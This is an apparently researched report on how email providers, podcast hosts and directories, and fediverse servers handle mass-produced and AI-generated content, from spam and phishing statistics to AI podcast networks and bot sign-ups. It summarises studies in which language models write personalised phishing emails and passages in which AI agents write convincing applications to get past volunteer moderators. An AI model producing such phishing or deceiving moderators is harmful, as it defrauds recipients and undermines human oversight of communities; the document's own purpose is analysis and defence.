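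An earlier Google rule requiring every sender to use some form of authentication cut the unauthenticated messages that Gmail users received by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. After the 2024 rules, these messages fell by a further 65%, or 265 billion in the year, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice, according to Google figures reported in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. In Cloudflare data cited by TechnologyChecker, the share of mail from domains with no DMARC policy fell from 6.54% to 5.26% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

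None of these numbers measures how much less spam people received, because a spammer who sets up SPF and DKIM correctly counts as an improvement in all of them.

### How much spam AI writes

The most careful estimate comes from researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, who worked with the security company Barracuda to study unsolicited and malicious emails sent from February 2022 to April 2025. Nobody can tell for certain whether AI wrote a given email, so they assumed that people had written almost everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They counted any email from that period that their detectors labelled as AI-written as a false alarm, and used the resulting error rate to judge later mail. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025 AI had written 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise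 attacks, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment.

The generated emails were more formal and had fewer errors than the other emails, but were no more urgent in tone. Some were rewordings of one another, and the researchers think attackers were testing which version got past filters and drew more clicks. The same kind of rewording defeats a text fingerprint on Usenet.

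Later counts disagree sharply. Baker and Cartier examined samples of phishing emails that had passed companies' filters and that employees then reported. They found signs of AI in 4% of the November 2025 sample, 56% in December and 40% in January 2026. The signs were superficial, such as emojis beside the main instruction, polished grammar and tidy labels hidden in the email's code. An attacker could avoid detection by removing the labels, and an email written by a person using a neat template could be counted by mistake. The November sample was also smaller. The jump between November and December may mean that a few large campaigns adopted new templates. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) cites a much higher estimate, 83%, from research quoted by the software company Kaseya.

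AI has made text easy to produce, but phishing attacks have not yet risen to match. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted 3.8 million attacks in 2025 and 3.76 million in 2024 in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report*. The group notes that mail systems now stop people from forwarding phishing emails to it, so it may be missing some. Still, a rise of 1% suggests that writing was never the main obstacle to phishing. Attackers also need accounts or domains that receivers will accept, and somewhere to collect the stolen passwords.

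### Whether it gets through, and whether it persuades

There is little evidence that AI-generated mail evades filters more often than human-written mail. For *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, researchers at Teesside University sent 63 phishing emails written by OpenAI's GPT-4o to accounts with three providers. Yahoo blocked 90% of them, while Gmail let 86% through and Outlook 96%. Yahoo also marked 58–66% of legitimate AI-written emails as spam, so it may have caught the phishing partly because it tends to flag AI-written mail in general. The sample is small, so the test is better evidence that filters vary between providers than that AI-written phishing evades them more often than human-written phishing.

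Baker and Cartier's figures for most of 2025 suggest that AI-generated mail had no such advantage. In the first eleven months, fewer than 5% of the phishing emails that reached their users showed signs of AI, when AI already wrote half of the spam in Barracuda's collection. If AI-generated mail got through more easily, one would expect it to make up a larger share of what arrived. The comparison is rough because one study covers phishing and the other mostly spam, and their detection methods differ.

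The evidence on persuasion is better, and it depends on personal detail. In Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, a university's phishing training became a field experiment on about 7,700 people. The researchers warned them in advance that a test would come, but not exactly when. AI models running on the researchers' own hardware searched the web for each target and wrote an email around what they found:

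| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% |

AI made no measurable difference to clicks on a generic email. Personalising an email with AI more than doubled the clicks, and an expert with seven minutes per target did better still, though only 99 of the expert's emails were delivered. The AI's advantage is cost, since at about $0.03 an email and a 10% click rate, each click costs roughly 30 cents, while the expert spent 29 minutes per click. The university's spam filter was set to let every message in, so the experiment measures only what happens after delivery.

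In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) found that 54% of volunteers who received fully automated personalized emails clicked, the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails. The 101 volunteers were split into groups averaging only 25 people. They had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails", so the click rates are probably higher than a real attacker would get. Much stronger models have since replaced those used in both studies, so the human lead that Czybik and colleagues measured may well have narrowed.

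Language models can also help detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 381 emails. It classified 97.25% of them correctly and flagged no legitimate email as phishing, but the test was too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 1%, which would be far too high for a provider that delivers billions of messages. The model did better when asked whether a message was suspicious than when asked about its purpose.

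### Who decides what is delivered

Reputation works best for the providers that see the most mail, which gives the largest ones great power over everyone else. Gmail alone has more than a billion users. In the first sixty days of 2024, as new Google and Yahoo rules took effect, Valimail saw 2.5 million domains add authentication or DMARC records. DMARC had been published since 2015 and was still two years from the standards track, but senders adopted it in large numbers when Google and Yahoo made it a condition of reaching their users.

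People who run small mail servers complain that the big providers refuse their messages even when everything is configured correctly, and the providers' own policies show how this can happen. Yahoo counts the reputation of the whole network, so a server at a cheap hosting company is judged partly by the other servers on its network. Under its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, Microsoft may refuse connections from "dynamic" IP addresses, the changing kind that internet providers typically give to homes. Microsoft's support page for senders has also carried a notice that an unspecified issue might cause it to reject some IP addresses temporarily at higher rates. Low volume is another handicap, because a single complaint gives a server that sends 100 messages a day a complaint rate of 1%.

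Senders have limited routes of appeal. Google offers mitigation only to bulk senders that meet all its requirements. Read literally, this excludes anyone who sends too little mail to count as a bulk sender. Yahoo accepts requests from new senders and may adjust their reputation, but it keeps no list of approved senders and makes no guarantees.

Large providers face no such pressure from small ones. Baker and Cartier found that most malicious emails come from Google's and Microsoft's own services. A small operator that blocked Gmail for this would cut its users off from much of their legitimate mail. Usenet administrators could threaten UUNET because their users could do without its customers' posts for a week.

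The providers reply that the rules protect readers and require only what careful senders already do. Google argues that badly secured bulk senders help attackers avoid detection, and it relies largely on recipients' complaints to judge which mail is unwanted. This is a fair defence of the rules for bulk mail, since Google and Microsoft publish the thresholds and a competent sender can meet them. It is a weaker defence of refusing mail because of a network's reputation, since a small operator cannot see the score or control the other senders on the network.

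Many small operators therefore pay a company such as Mailgun to send their outgoing mail. Mailgun keeps spammers off its service to protect the customers who share its IP addresses. The operator keeps its domain and its users' mailboxes but depends on another company to deliver their messages.

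## Podcasting over RSS and mass-produced AI shows

Email operators put much of their effort into refusing messages because email reaches people who never asked for it. Podcast listeners have to look for a show and press play, so people who mass-produce podcasts need their shows to appear in searches. Most of these producers also want advertisers to pay for the few listeners they get. Nobody owns podcasting as a whole, but search and advertising both run through a fairly small number of companies.

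### From feed to listener

Every podcast has a feed, a text file on the web in the RSS (Really Simple Syndication) format. The feed gives the show's title, artwork and description and lists its episodes, each with a link to an audio file.

Suppose a teacher makes a show about canals. She uploads her episodes to a hosting company such as RSS.com, Spreaker or Transistor, which stores the audio and keeps the feed up to date. She gives the feed's address to directories, chiefly Apple Podcasts and Spotify, so people can find the show. Once a listener follows it, their app checks for new episodes and plays them.

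She can also let the host put advertisements in her episodes. Software chooses the ads when a listener downloads an episode, and advertisers pay for each one delivered. The host keeps part of the money, 30% at RSS.com and 41% at Spreaker, according to two reports in the trade newsletter Podnews, *The company cloning famous podcasts* and *Podcast Index*. Advertisers pay even when the listener stops after a few seconds, as the newsletter's own podcast, Podnews Weekly Review, has pointed out.

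A host that objects to a show can delete its audio, but the teacher can move her feed to another host. The old host redirects the feed's address to the new one, and followers keep their downloads and their place in the show, according to Apple Podcasts' *How to change hosting providers*. She can also run the feed from her own web server.

A directory that drops a show removes it only from its own search. In 2018 Apple, Spotify, Stitcher and RadioPublic all dropped the Infowars podcast of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. Some platforms acted within hours of one another, often without explaining which rule Jones had broken, according to Cyberlaw Clinic's *How Podcast Platforms Respond to Hate Speech* (2018). Together, these removals came close to taking the show off the whole network, but they required a public uproar, which a dull show about knitting is unlikely to cause.

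### How many new shows are generated

Google's Audio Overview, which turns documents into a conversation between synthetic hosts, was the first mass-market podcast generator, and a wave of startups followed it, according to The Star's *Mass-produced AI podcasts disrupt a fragile industry*. The main counts of the resulting podcasts come from the Podcast Index, an open, independent podcast directory that Adam Curry and Dave Jones started in 2020.

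Podnews' *More new AI-generated podcasts than human ones* reported that on 15 April 2026 the Index classed 45.7% of the shows added in the previous 24 hours as possibly AI-made and 44.6% as "likely legitimate". The remaining tenth presumably included spam and gambling feeds, which the Index also tracks. In early May a nine-day count found signs of AI in 4,243 of 10,871 new feeds (39%), according to Landymore's *Approaching Half of New Podcasts Appear to Be AI Slop*. That seems to be the latest published count of the AI share.

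The Index uses AI to identify AI-made shows, and neither report gives an error rate. If the classifier caught every generated show but also flagged one human show in ten, the true share would be about 32%, not the reported 39%. If it instead missed generated shows with good voices, the true share would be above 39%.

A few producers also have a large effect on the figures. The startup Inception Point AI released 325 new shows on Tuesday 14 April, almost a fifth of all the new shows that day. If that day was typical, the company made roughly two-fifths of the shows the Index flagged as AI-made. It has since almost stopped releasing new shows, so the share could now be quite different.

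The number of new feeds also doesn't measure how much people listen. In one week in March 2026, 189,684 podcasts published at least one episode, according to Podnews' *AI in podcasts*. The May count equals about 3,300 generated shows a week, under 2% of the podcasts active in that March week. But at the same rate, a year would add more than 170,000 generated shows, nearly as many as the podcasts active that week.

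Jones has also said that automated feeds are overwhelming the Index and that managing them is a real expense, according to *Podcast Index Warns of “AI Slop”*. In April the Index began to publish a machine-readable list of new shows that it had marked as spam, phishing or "low-effort AI", at an address ending in /recent/problematic. Hosts and apps can use the list to decide what to refuse or hide, as Usenet operators did with NoCeM lists, while the shows stay in the catalogue for researchers. The Index has also removed some shows itself. Podnews noticed that it sporadically removed Inception Point's shows, though Podnews still counted more than 8,000 of them.

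### What an episode has to earn

In 2025 Inception Point was publishing about 3,000 podcast episodes a week with eight employees. Jeanine Wright, who runs the company, was previously chief operating officer of the podcast company Wondery. TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week* (2025) reported that each episode cost $1 and needed 20 listeners to make a profit. Spreaker hosted the shows and supplied the ads, according to Podnews' *The podcast factory making 3,000 episodes a week*.

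Twenty listeners can cover $1 only if each brings in five cents, or $50 per thousand listeners. An episode with four ads would have to earn $12.50 per thousand plays of each ad, after the host took its share. Bloomberg's *Startup CEO Vows to Keep Mass Publishing AI Podcasts* (2025) gives the threshold as 20 impressions, or plays of an ad, rather than 20 listeners, which would require $50 per thousand plays.

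The 20-listener threshold also leaves out overhead, as *5,000 Podcasts. 3,000 Episodes a Week. $1 Cost Per Episode* notes. If each of the eight employees cost the company $100,000 a year, their pay would add about $5 to every episode and raise the break-even audience to roughly 120. TheWrap's totals of 12 million downloads and 175,000 episodes give an average of about 70 downloads per episode. The salary is only an assumption, but the calculation shows that reaching 20 listeners per episode is little evidence that the company could support itself.

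A podcast with a small audience can still be profitable for a producer with no staff. Some hosting companies let shows of any audience size join their advertising marketplaces, and Quartz gives the example of a podcast about cranberries that could make a profit from a handful of listeners.

Wright's main defence is that cheap production serves people the industry has always ignored. A pollen report for one city could never earn enough to pay a human presenter. In *Jeanine Wright*, a Podcast Business Journal interview, she said that many listeners came back, that few left when a host declared itself to be AI, and that no advertiser had ever objected. She expects people to care less over time whether AI made something, as happened with digital photography. She also conceded that some early episodes were very bad and that staff could not listen to the vast majority of episodes before release,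 though she said they did listen to political news and health advice first.

That last assurance is hard to reconcile with what the company did later. One day in April 2026, it published twenty wellness shows in less than 75 minutes, or under four minutes per show, on subjects such as panic attacks, gambling addiction and vaccinations. Someone could have reviewed them beforehand, but the company released 325 shows on a single day that same week. A Spanish biography of the writer Julio Cortázar contained a passage in English in which an AI tool repeatedly asked for clarification, and its Spanish audio never disclosed the use of AI. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, listened to 19 episodes and heard startling groans, randomly repeated words and nonsensical sentences.

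Another producer, The Daily News Now!, published even more episodes, with over 350,000 in about a month, or some 11,000 a day, according to Indicator's *This AI-generated podcast network publishes 11,000 episodes a day*. One of its shows released an episode about a student pole vaulter 17 minutes after the student newspaper published its article, and it contained nearly all the same facts. The network's creator, Corey Cambridge, replied that such examples were errors and a tiny fraction of the output.

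Inception Point gave up on volume without any directory or host forcing it to. In August 2026 it renamed itself Liquid Studios, and only two of its five listed leaders appeared on the new website, according to Podnews' *July’s top podcast ad spender*. By late September it had about 300 active shows and had stopped trying to earn money from them. Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026) quotes Wright as saying that some of the publicity had been "a PR strategy to get attention". She told the newsletter that the catalogue itself "was never a stunt". (Podnews has since run a pilot project with Liquid Studios.)

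### Light Knot Studios and Beatline Sports

In April 2026 the maker of the *History of the Germans* podcast found a show with a similar name and artwork. It belonged to Light Knot Studios, which had imitated more than 75 successful history podcasts. One of the imitations, *The Hardcore History Podcast*, had artwork that looked at a glance like the artwork for Dan Carlin's *Hardcore History*. Each show published short daily episodes written and voiced by AI, with two ads at the start and two at the end by default. Light Knot earned money when a listener opened the wrong show, whether or not they liked the episode.

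Light Knot had not copied any audio, which made complaints difficult, and Podnews doubted that copyright or trademark law covered the case. Sounds Profitable's *Outsiders Buying Podcasts, Cloned Popular Show Art, & More* (2026) reports a more hopeful view from the podcast lawyer Lindsay Bowen, who thought the original shows might sue for copyright or trademark infringement, or under the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute. Any of these lawsuits would be slow and expensive for somebody who makes a history podcast at home.

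Light Knot's host, RSS.com, acted much faster than a court could. It first turned off advertising but left most of the shows online, saying it was assessing them one by one. It removed them on 13 April, as Podnews was finishing its report. (The editor of Podnews advises RSS.com, as the newsletter disclosed.) RSS.com pays for ads only on shows with a paid subscription and at least ten listeners in the past 30 days, according to Sounds Profitable's *Industry on Generative AI Podcast Content*. If that rule already applied in April, it would not have stopped a clone from earning ad money, because ten people can easily mistake a clone for the real show. RSS.com's co-founder Alberto Betella described anything the company missed as "a scale problem, not a policy one".

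Light Knot's owner, Ibnul Jaif Farabi, had told critics on Reddit to adapt or perish. Around 20 August he started again with Beatline Sports, which publishes a daily episode for every team in eight professional leagues and two college sports. Sports fans noticed it in November, when clips of its hosts mispronouncing players' names spread online. Podnews' *An AI slopcaster returns* (2026) found that none of the shows disclosed the use of AI. It also reported that since April Farabi had been unable to sign up with any hosting company that would earn him advertising money. He hosted the feeds himself and asked for donations.

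The newsletter put his output at more than 2,000 podcasts a day for an apparent cost of five cents. Defector's *There's A New Disruptor Throwing Terrible AI Slop At Sports Fans* (2026) quotes Farabi's post, the source of the five-cent figure. He wrote that one person was making "300+ sports podcasts daily" with custom models on ordinary processors, and that "the whole thing" cost about five cents a day "altogether". That figure was for about 300 episodes, not 2,000, or less than a fiftieth of a cent each. He did not list what it covers. Five cents would buy enough electricity to run a 100-watt computer for about three hours, so the figure may be roughly right for power alone, but it can hardly include the computer or his own time.

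A screenshot Farabi posted showed 158,208 downloads in 30 days. At 2,000 episodes a day, he would have published 60,000 in that time, an average of 2.6 downloads per episode. At 300 a day, the count Defector also uses, the average is 17.6. Both averages are slightly too high for new episodes, because some people will have downloaded older ones. Podnews believes the shows divert listeners from better ones, but download figures don't show what those people would otherwise have played. Adam Peddle, who co-hosts a podcast about the Toronto Blue Jays, is not worried yet. He told Hunter, in *Blue Jays podcasters weigh in on the wave of AI sports podcasts*, that people listen for a host's personality and that he heard very little of it on Beatline.

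At the five cents per download that Inception Point's break-even figure implies, those downloads would have earned Farabi about $7,900 in the month. Cutting him off from advertising probably cost him real money, and it had more effect than deleting his shows. But it did not stop him, because he had almost no costs to recover. A publisher who wants attention, or customers for another product (Farabi also promotes a small AI company), can carry on without ads. The remaining option is for directories and apps to decline to list the feeds.

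Refusal by hosts may also matter less in future because Meta's AI assistant Muse, available since September 2026, can research a podcast, record it with artificial voices and host it on Meta's own servers. Podnews' *More fake shows on the way, as Meta’s Muse gets into podcasting* (2026) reported more than 20 such shows by 11 November.

### The hosts' code on copied shows

Podcasters also had their shows copied in the same months. To win customers, hosting companies let people import an existing show by pasting in its feed address, and some people imported shows that were not theirs and collected the advertising money. The Podcast Index publishes its whole catalogue as a weekly file, and James Cridland's *Data mining the Podcast Index and RSS feeds* explains how anyone can search it on an ordinary computer. According to Spot and Web's Italian report *Podcast copiati e monetizzati* (2026),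 Podnews, which Cridland edits, used the data in October 2026 to identify 1,778 Spreaker shows that another host also carried. A week later 1,706 remained, including copies of shows from NBC News and Vox Media.

John Rosso, whose company Triton Digital owns Spreaker, replied in Podnews' *Triton Digital's Spreaker commits to fighting unauthorized podcast copies* (2026) that many duplicates were legitimate, such as shows in the middle of a move or second feeds with different ads. The 1,706 is therefore an upper limit on the unauthorized copies in that list. Rosso still promised that by the end of the year Spreaker would start emailing the owner named in the original feed, looking the show up in Apple's directory and the Podcast Index before publication, and requiring an extra approval before a suspected duplicate can carry ads.

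Cridland also proposed rules for the whole industry, in Podnews' *A Code of Practice for podcast migrations* (2026). Hosts that follow them:

- do not import a show while its feed carries a "locked" tag, and offer that tag to their own customers
- tell the original creator about the import, at least by email
- allow no advertising income, and no one-click submission to directories, until the old feed redirects to the new one

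The redirect works as an identity check because only someone who controls the old feed can set it up. RedCircle, RSS.com, Spreaker and Transistor were the first to sign the code, on 9 November, and Captivate joined two days later. PodSovereign, open-source software that people run on their own servers, adopted it on 1 December, according to Podnews' *PodSovereign adopts Podcast Migration Code of Practice to protect podcasters who switch hosts* (2026).

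The code would not have affected Light Knot, which imported nothing. A redirect can prove who controls a feed, but not whether a new show is exploiting an older show's name. Spreaker's directory search might catch a clone if it compared titles and artwork as well as feeds, though Rosso did not promise that.

### Yes, no or no answer

Listeners cannot learn from any of these measures whether a show is AI-made. For over a year, developers of new podcast features argued about how a feed could carry that information. Some wanted tags for each AI tool that a podcaster had used, others a percentage, and others a broader tag that would also cover sponsorship. They also disagreed about whether to create a new tag at all. Betella's *AI Disclosure in Podcasting* adds that hosts and apps would each wait for the other to support a tag first.

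Two hosts, Spreaker and RSS.com, went ahead without agreement. At the end of 2025 Spreaker added a checkbox that put a notice on the show's Spreaker page and in the episode description. In early March 2026 RSS.com began writing the podcaster's answer into the feed itself, where any app can read it, and Spreaker followed a few days later. Both use the existing free-text tag podcast:txt. Its designers meant it partly for codes that prove who owns a feed, according to Podnews' *Buzzsprout tackles podcast spam email*.

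The podcaster can answer yes, answer no or not answer. If there is no answer, the host writes nothing, so old episodes whose makers were never asked stay unlabeled. Betella's test is whether AI is the performer. A synthetic narrator calls for a yes, but using AI to remove background noise or make a transcript does not.

The Podcast Standards Project's *AI Content Disclosure in Podcasting*, a demonstration of a proposal for the industry, shows how the answers for individual episodes would determine the answer for the whole show. The show would be a yes if any episode is a yes, a no only if every episode has an explicit no, and would otherwise have no value. The canal teacher would have to go back and answer for all 200 of her old episodes before her feed could state that the show is free of AI. Until then, her show would look the same to an app as Beatline, which discloses nothing.

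Apple's guidelines require podcasters to disclose, in both the audio and the show's details, when AI produces a material part of an episode (Betella cites sections 1.11 and 1.12). TheWrap reported in 2025 that Apple, Spotify and YouTube required no such disclosure, but Wright described the same "material portion" standard that year. The EU's AI Act adds legal duties for some kinds of content. But listeners see little of this in their apps. In spring 2026, Betella still described app labels and filters as the next step and named no app that had them.

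Betella, whose company released the signal, concedes that it relies on good faith. He compares it to the explicit-language tag, which Apple introduced in 2005 and podcasters have filled in themselves ever since. The comparison is imperfect because anyone who hears swearing can report a show that claims to be clean, while a listener often cannot prove that a voice is synthetic. Proving it will get harder as synthetic voices improve.

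The stronger part of his argument is that once a host asks the question, a publisher who ticks "no" on a generated show has made a false statement, which the host can act on. But a mass producer doesn't need to lie, because leaving the box blank is allowed and makes a generated episode look the same as an old human-made one. John McDermott, whose company makes podcasts with AI, told Podnews in March that he was happy to disclose but did not want to be "unnecessarily penalized for it". The penalty seems small now, if Wright is right that few listeners leave. It would grow if an app let people hide every show marked "yes", and publishers would then have more reason to leave the box blank. An app could also hide unmarked shows, but that would remove most of podcasting's back catalogue.

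Hosts could close part of this gap by requiring an answer before they pay for ads, just as the code makes them wait for a redirect. This would apply to publishers like Light Knot in April, but not to Beatline in November, because Farabi is now his own host.

People may not believe a podcast's host is human even when they are truthfully told so. In 2026 the NFL put new episodes with an unidentified host on an old podcast feed. Its audio partner iHeart, which also owns Spreaker, opened them with a guarantee that the host was human. Front Office Sports (2026) reported that many people on X still suspected AI.

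## Mastodon and the fediverse: moderation server by server

In podcasting, a few hosting and directory companies can cut off much of a mass producer's income. The fediverse, the network of servers that exchange posts through ActivityPub, has no such companies. Its servers run many different programs, including Mastodon, which resembles X; Misskey, a similar program popular in Japan; and Lemmy and PieFed, which host discussion forums. Volunteers run most of the servers, and each operator decides what to accept from other servers.

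### What one operator can do

When a Mastodon user posts publicly, every server where they have followers receives a copy. If the post breaks the rules of the user's own server, the operator can delete it, and the server then sends out a deletion notice. Mastodon servers that receive the notice delete their copies automatically, but a copy that travelled by an indirect route may remain because the notice never reaches the server holding it.

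Ben's operator can delete only the copy on his own server. He can report the post to Alyssa's operator, but *Securing Federated Platforms* (Roth and Lai, 2024) notes that moderators have little power to make another server act. If he keeps having trouble with her server, he can act against the whole server.

| Action | Effect on the operator's own server | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a local user's post | The post disappears | Other servers receive a request to delete their copies |
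| Delete the copy of a remote post | The post disappears for local users | None |
| Limit a remote server | Only people who follow its users see their posts | None |
| Suspend a remote server | Its posts and media disappear, and all follows between the two servers end | Its users lose contact with the operator's users |
| Close registration, or approve each applicant | Few or no new accounts | Spammers lose a place to post from |

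Suspending another server, also called defederation, ends every follow between the two servers, which some operators don't expect. *Spam Comes To The Fediverse* (2023), by the operator of the small Canadian server Sunny Garden, warns that lifting the suspension does not restore those follows. In the month it was published, spammers attacked mastodon.social, one of the largest servers, and sign-ups there jumped from about three a minute to 900, according to Krebs on Security (2023). Sunny Garden's operator saw at least two other servers suspend mastodon.social without realising that they would lose these follows.

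Deliberate suspension can isolate a server almost completely. In 2019 Gab, a social network popular on the far right, switched to Mastodon's software, largely to get around Apple's and Google's bans on its app. Mastodon's founder, Eugen Rochko, had no power to expel it, but the most popular servers each blocked it. The effect resembled a Usenet Death Penalty, though nobody had declared one. More than 99% of Gab's users ended up in contact only with one another, according to *Moderating the Fediverse* by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. Gab then cut off the servers that had not blocked it.

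Gab was easy to block because all its posts came from one server with a known name. Spammers can instead open accounts on hundreds of servers whose other users have done nothing wrong.

### The spam attacks of 2024

On 16 February 2024, automated accounts began flooding the fediverse with spam. TechCrunch reported that the cause was apparently a quarrel between teenagers on two Japanese-language servers of the chat service Discord. Their bot ran inside Discord, so the attackers did not need their own computer to host it. It opened accounts on fediverse servers that let anyone join, favouring small ones that nobody was watching. Emelia Smith, a software engineer who works on safety in the fediverse, told Discord that the attack was costing server operators hundreds or thousands of dollars, but she received only form replies.

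Rochko urged operators to approve new accounts by hand and to block disposable email addresses, according to TechRadar's *Mastodon is being hit with an increasing number of spam attacks*. That advice didn't help servers whose operators had stopped reading messages, so Mastodon changed its software. From version 4.2.8, new servers start with registration closed, and a server closes registration automatically if no moderator has logged in for a week.

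Sunny Garden (2024) explains that this could reach even neglected servers because many of them use specialist hosting companies, which upgrade all their customers' servers at once. The change came too late to do much about the wave, which ended after almost a week, when the teenagers had made peace or got bored. Sunny Garden had 517 active users that month and handled 57 reports, probably a record. It cost $105 (Canadian) to run and received $69 in donations.

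On 8 October the spam returned, apparently from the same script. Each post mentioned ten people, so hundreds of thousands of users received notifications. Bridges, which copy posts between networks, carried some of the spam to Bluesky.

This time moderators could organise on IFTAS Connect, a forum run by Independent Federated Trust and Safety (IFTAS), a US non-profit that supports volunteer moderators. IFTAS's *Coordinated Community Response Mitigates Fediverse Spam Attack* (2024) reports that members had a shared spreadsheet of the servers sending spam within an hour of the first sightings. In February moderators had put much of their effort into blocking a growing list of such servers. In October they noticed that fewer than 100 servers were sending the spam, while perhaps 30,000 servers, groups and bridges would need a warning about it, so they decided to contact the servers sending it.

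They wrote an alert in English, translated it into Japanese and Chinese, and looked up the operators' addresses. Only the operators could close registration and delete the accounts, and they began doing so. After 24 hours ten servers were still sending spam. IFTAS advised everyone to limit those ten and complained to the companies that hosted them. That left six abandoned servers, or "ghost ships". IFTAS added them to its Do Not Interact list, and FediCheck, its web service for moderators, then blocked them automatically on the servers that used it. Almost all the spam had stopped within 48 hours.

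IFTAS thinks Mastodon's new defaults probably helped. But those defaults cannot explain most of the success, because most of the October spam came from servers running Misskey.

### Shared blocklists

The last step in October relied on a blocklist, and more operators now use such lists. In IFTAS's 2025 survey, 58% of respondents used them, up from 50% a year earlier.

Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, collected data on 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 of them (20%) published the list of servers they blocked, and fewer than half of those gave reasons. Spam was the most common reason, on 70% of the lists that gave any, followed by harassment or trolling (50%) and bots (47%). Larger servers were more likely to publish their lists (45% of those with at least 1,000 users, compared with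 14% of those with 10 to 24).

The study also compared five lists that people publish for others to adopt. Several work by consensus. One, Seirdy's Tier-0, includes a server only if at least 15 of 27 source lists block it. Its maintainer does not name the sources, so an operator who adopts the list cannot tell whether 15 people investigated a server independently or copied one another. Consensus can also miss servers that harass minorities. IFTAS built its CARIAD list from the blocks of large servers, and one interviewee pointed out that it offers little protection to Black, Asian or transgender users, whose harassers the large servers may not have blocked.

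The researchers interviewed twelve people, nearly all of them moderators, who disagreed about how serious it is to block a server by mistake. One said it is "not the end of the world", since someone will complain, whereas failing to block a bad server could expose users to harassment. Another had seen organised groups get queer people banned from social media by reporting them in bulk, and worried that something similar could happen with servers. A third did not want to apply "someone else's moral judgment" to a whole community and thought some reasons for blocking, such as the use of another language, were arbitrary.

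The study does not measure how often the lists are wrong. They are probably most reliable against servers like Gab or the six ghost ships, which have few users worth hearing from. They are much less precise when spammers use a working server. Sunny Garden noted that some of the servers in the February attack ended up widely blocked, which would have cut off any real members from their contacts elsewhere.

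### What became of IFTAS

IFTAS, which had coordinated the response to the October attack, was short of money by March 2025. That month it discontinued FediCheck, leaving it online in read-only form and releasing its code, and closed a service that scanned for child abuse images (IFTAS, 2025). It had raised just over $5,000 in extra donations from its community since January. On 30 October 2025 it also closed Connect, citing reduced funding and the small number of moderators who took an active part, and offered them private groups on Signal instead (IFTAS, 2025).

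The blocklists are still available as files. In July 2026 IFTAS told operators to download them instead of using its web service, which was broken (*deprecation notice cariad domain observatory transition*, 2026). Operators can choose a list of servers that at least 51%, 66% or 80% of the sources block, or one that people have reviewed. Some server software, such as GoToSocial, can import a list automatically, so it now does part of what FediCheck did.

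The operators who use these lists are short of money and people too. IFTAS's *2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Needs Assessment Report* (2026) covers 184 services with about seven million accounts and 290 moderators. It reports one moderator for every 3,500 active accounts, compared with one for every 1,200 the year before, though IFTAS cautions that a different mix of respondents may explain some of the change. The services that shared their finances took in a combined $13,933 a month and had fixed costs of $21,402. One moderator in five reported trauma or burnout.

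A pro-Russian propaganda campaign has since tested these defences. IFTAS's *Coordinated Pro-Russian Propaganda Network Targeting ActivityPub and ATProto Services* (2025) counted 571 accounts as of 25 October 2025 and reported that some operators were unwilling to remove them or did not respond to requests. By 29 May 2026, IFTAS (2026) had counted more than 2,500 accounts on 180 Mastodon servers. The accounts followed one another so that more servers would receive their posts, and created invitation links to let in more bots. IFTAS reported each account it found, and operators had suspended about 60% of them.

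The October 2024 spam annoyed hundreds of thousands of people at once, so everyone wanted it removed. The propaganda accounts, however, average about 14 per server, and an operator who sees only the ones on their own server has little reason to suspect a campaign of thousands.

### Applicants that write well

Approving new accounts by hand was good advice in early 2024, because a script could open a thousand accounts but could not give a convincing reason for joining a server for, say, Welsh gardeners. Language models can now write one. In July 2025 Kyle Kingsbury's *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess* described spammers who had applied to his niche Mastodon server. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Kingsbury suspects that a market-research company or its subcontractor used a language model to assess the server, write a plausible application and then post links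 to the company's reports.

Moderators could identify those accounts because they posted obvious spam from Indian internet addresses, and the server had few users in India. Kingsbury expected spammers to fix both problems easily. He thought that if a bot first spent a few weeks chatting about the community's interests, moderators could not reliably tell it from a person with an unusual hobby. Wrongly refusing someone "costs a real human being their connection to a niche community".

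By June 2026 AI bots were overwhelming the application process on fediverse servers, according to fediversereport, a newsletter account that covers these networks. In August Michael Szell (2026), who helps run datasci.social, a server for data scientists, reported that attempted sign-ups had risen by more than 1,000% in a few weeks. The server added a rule, "Only human users", though he did not expect the bots to obey it. In September IFTAS began collecting advice on what it called "Boom Protocol" spam, which it classed as bulk account creation by AI agents. That month the operator of the Italian server mastodon.uno, posting as mastodon admin (2026), wrote that some of the better-equipped servers had recovered from an attack by AI bots, while a smaller one, poliverso.org, had gone offline several times in a few days.

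These are the operators' own attributions, and an ordinary script could also produce a flood of sign-ups. Either way, someone had to read the applications. An operator who recognises a bot usually has no quick way to warn other servers, where the same bot may be applying with a different story.

### AI as a moderator's assistant

Operators could themselves use language models to read those applications. In *Attitudes, Imagined Roles, and Governance Boundaries for AI in Decentralized Social Media*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 20 operators what help they would accept from AI. Most wanted an assistant that a moderator could overrule. Several asked for context, such as the message a reported post was replying to, or whether the post's author had been insulting people for months. One described a spam manager that would delete an account only if it showed several warning signs, such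 as a junk email address, a strange name full of numbers and dozens of links. Another compared the ideal tool to email filtering, where a provider that learns to recognise spam in one mailbox can protect all the others.

They did not want software to do anything that a person could not undo, and many wanted it to start with no power to act. Most made an exception only for extreme illegal material, mainly images of child abuse. They had practical reasons for caution. Nine of the 20 work on servers for LGBTQ+ people, where members use reclaimed slurs among themselves, and some had seen automated systems on the big platforms punish this as hate speech. One British operator, however, saw no way to moderate the fediverse effectively without AI.

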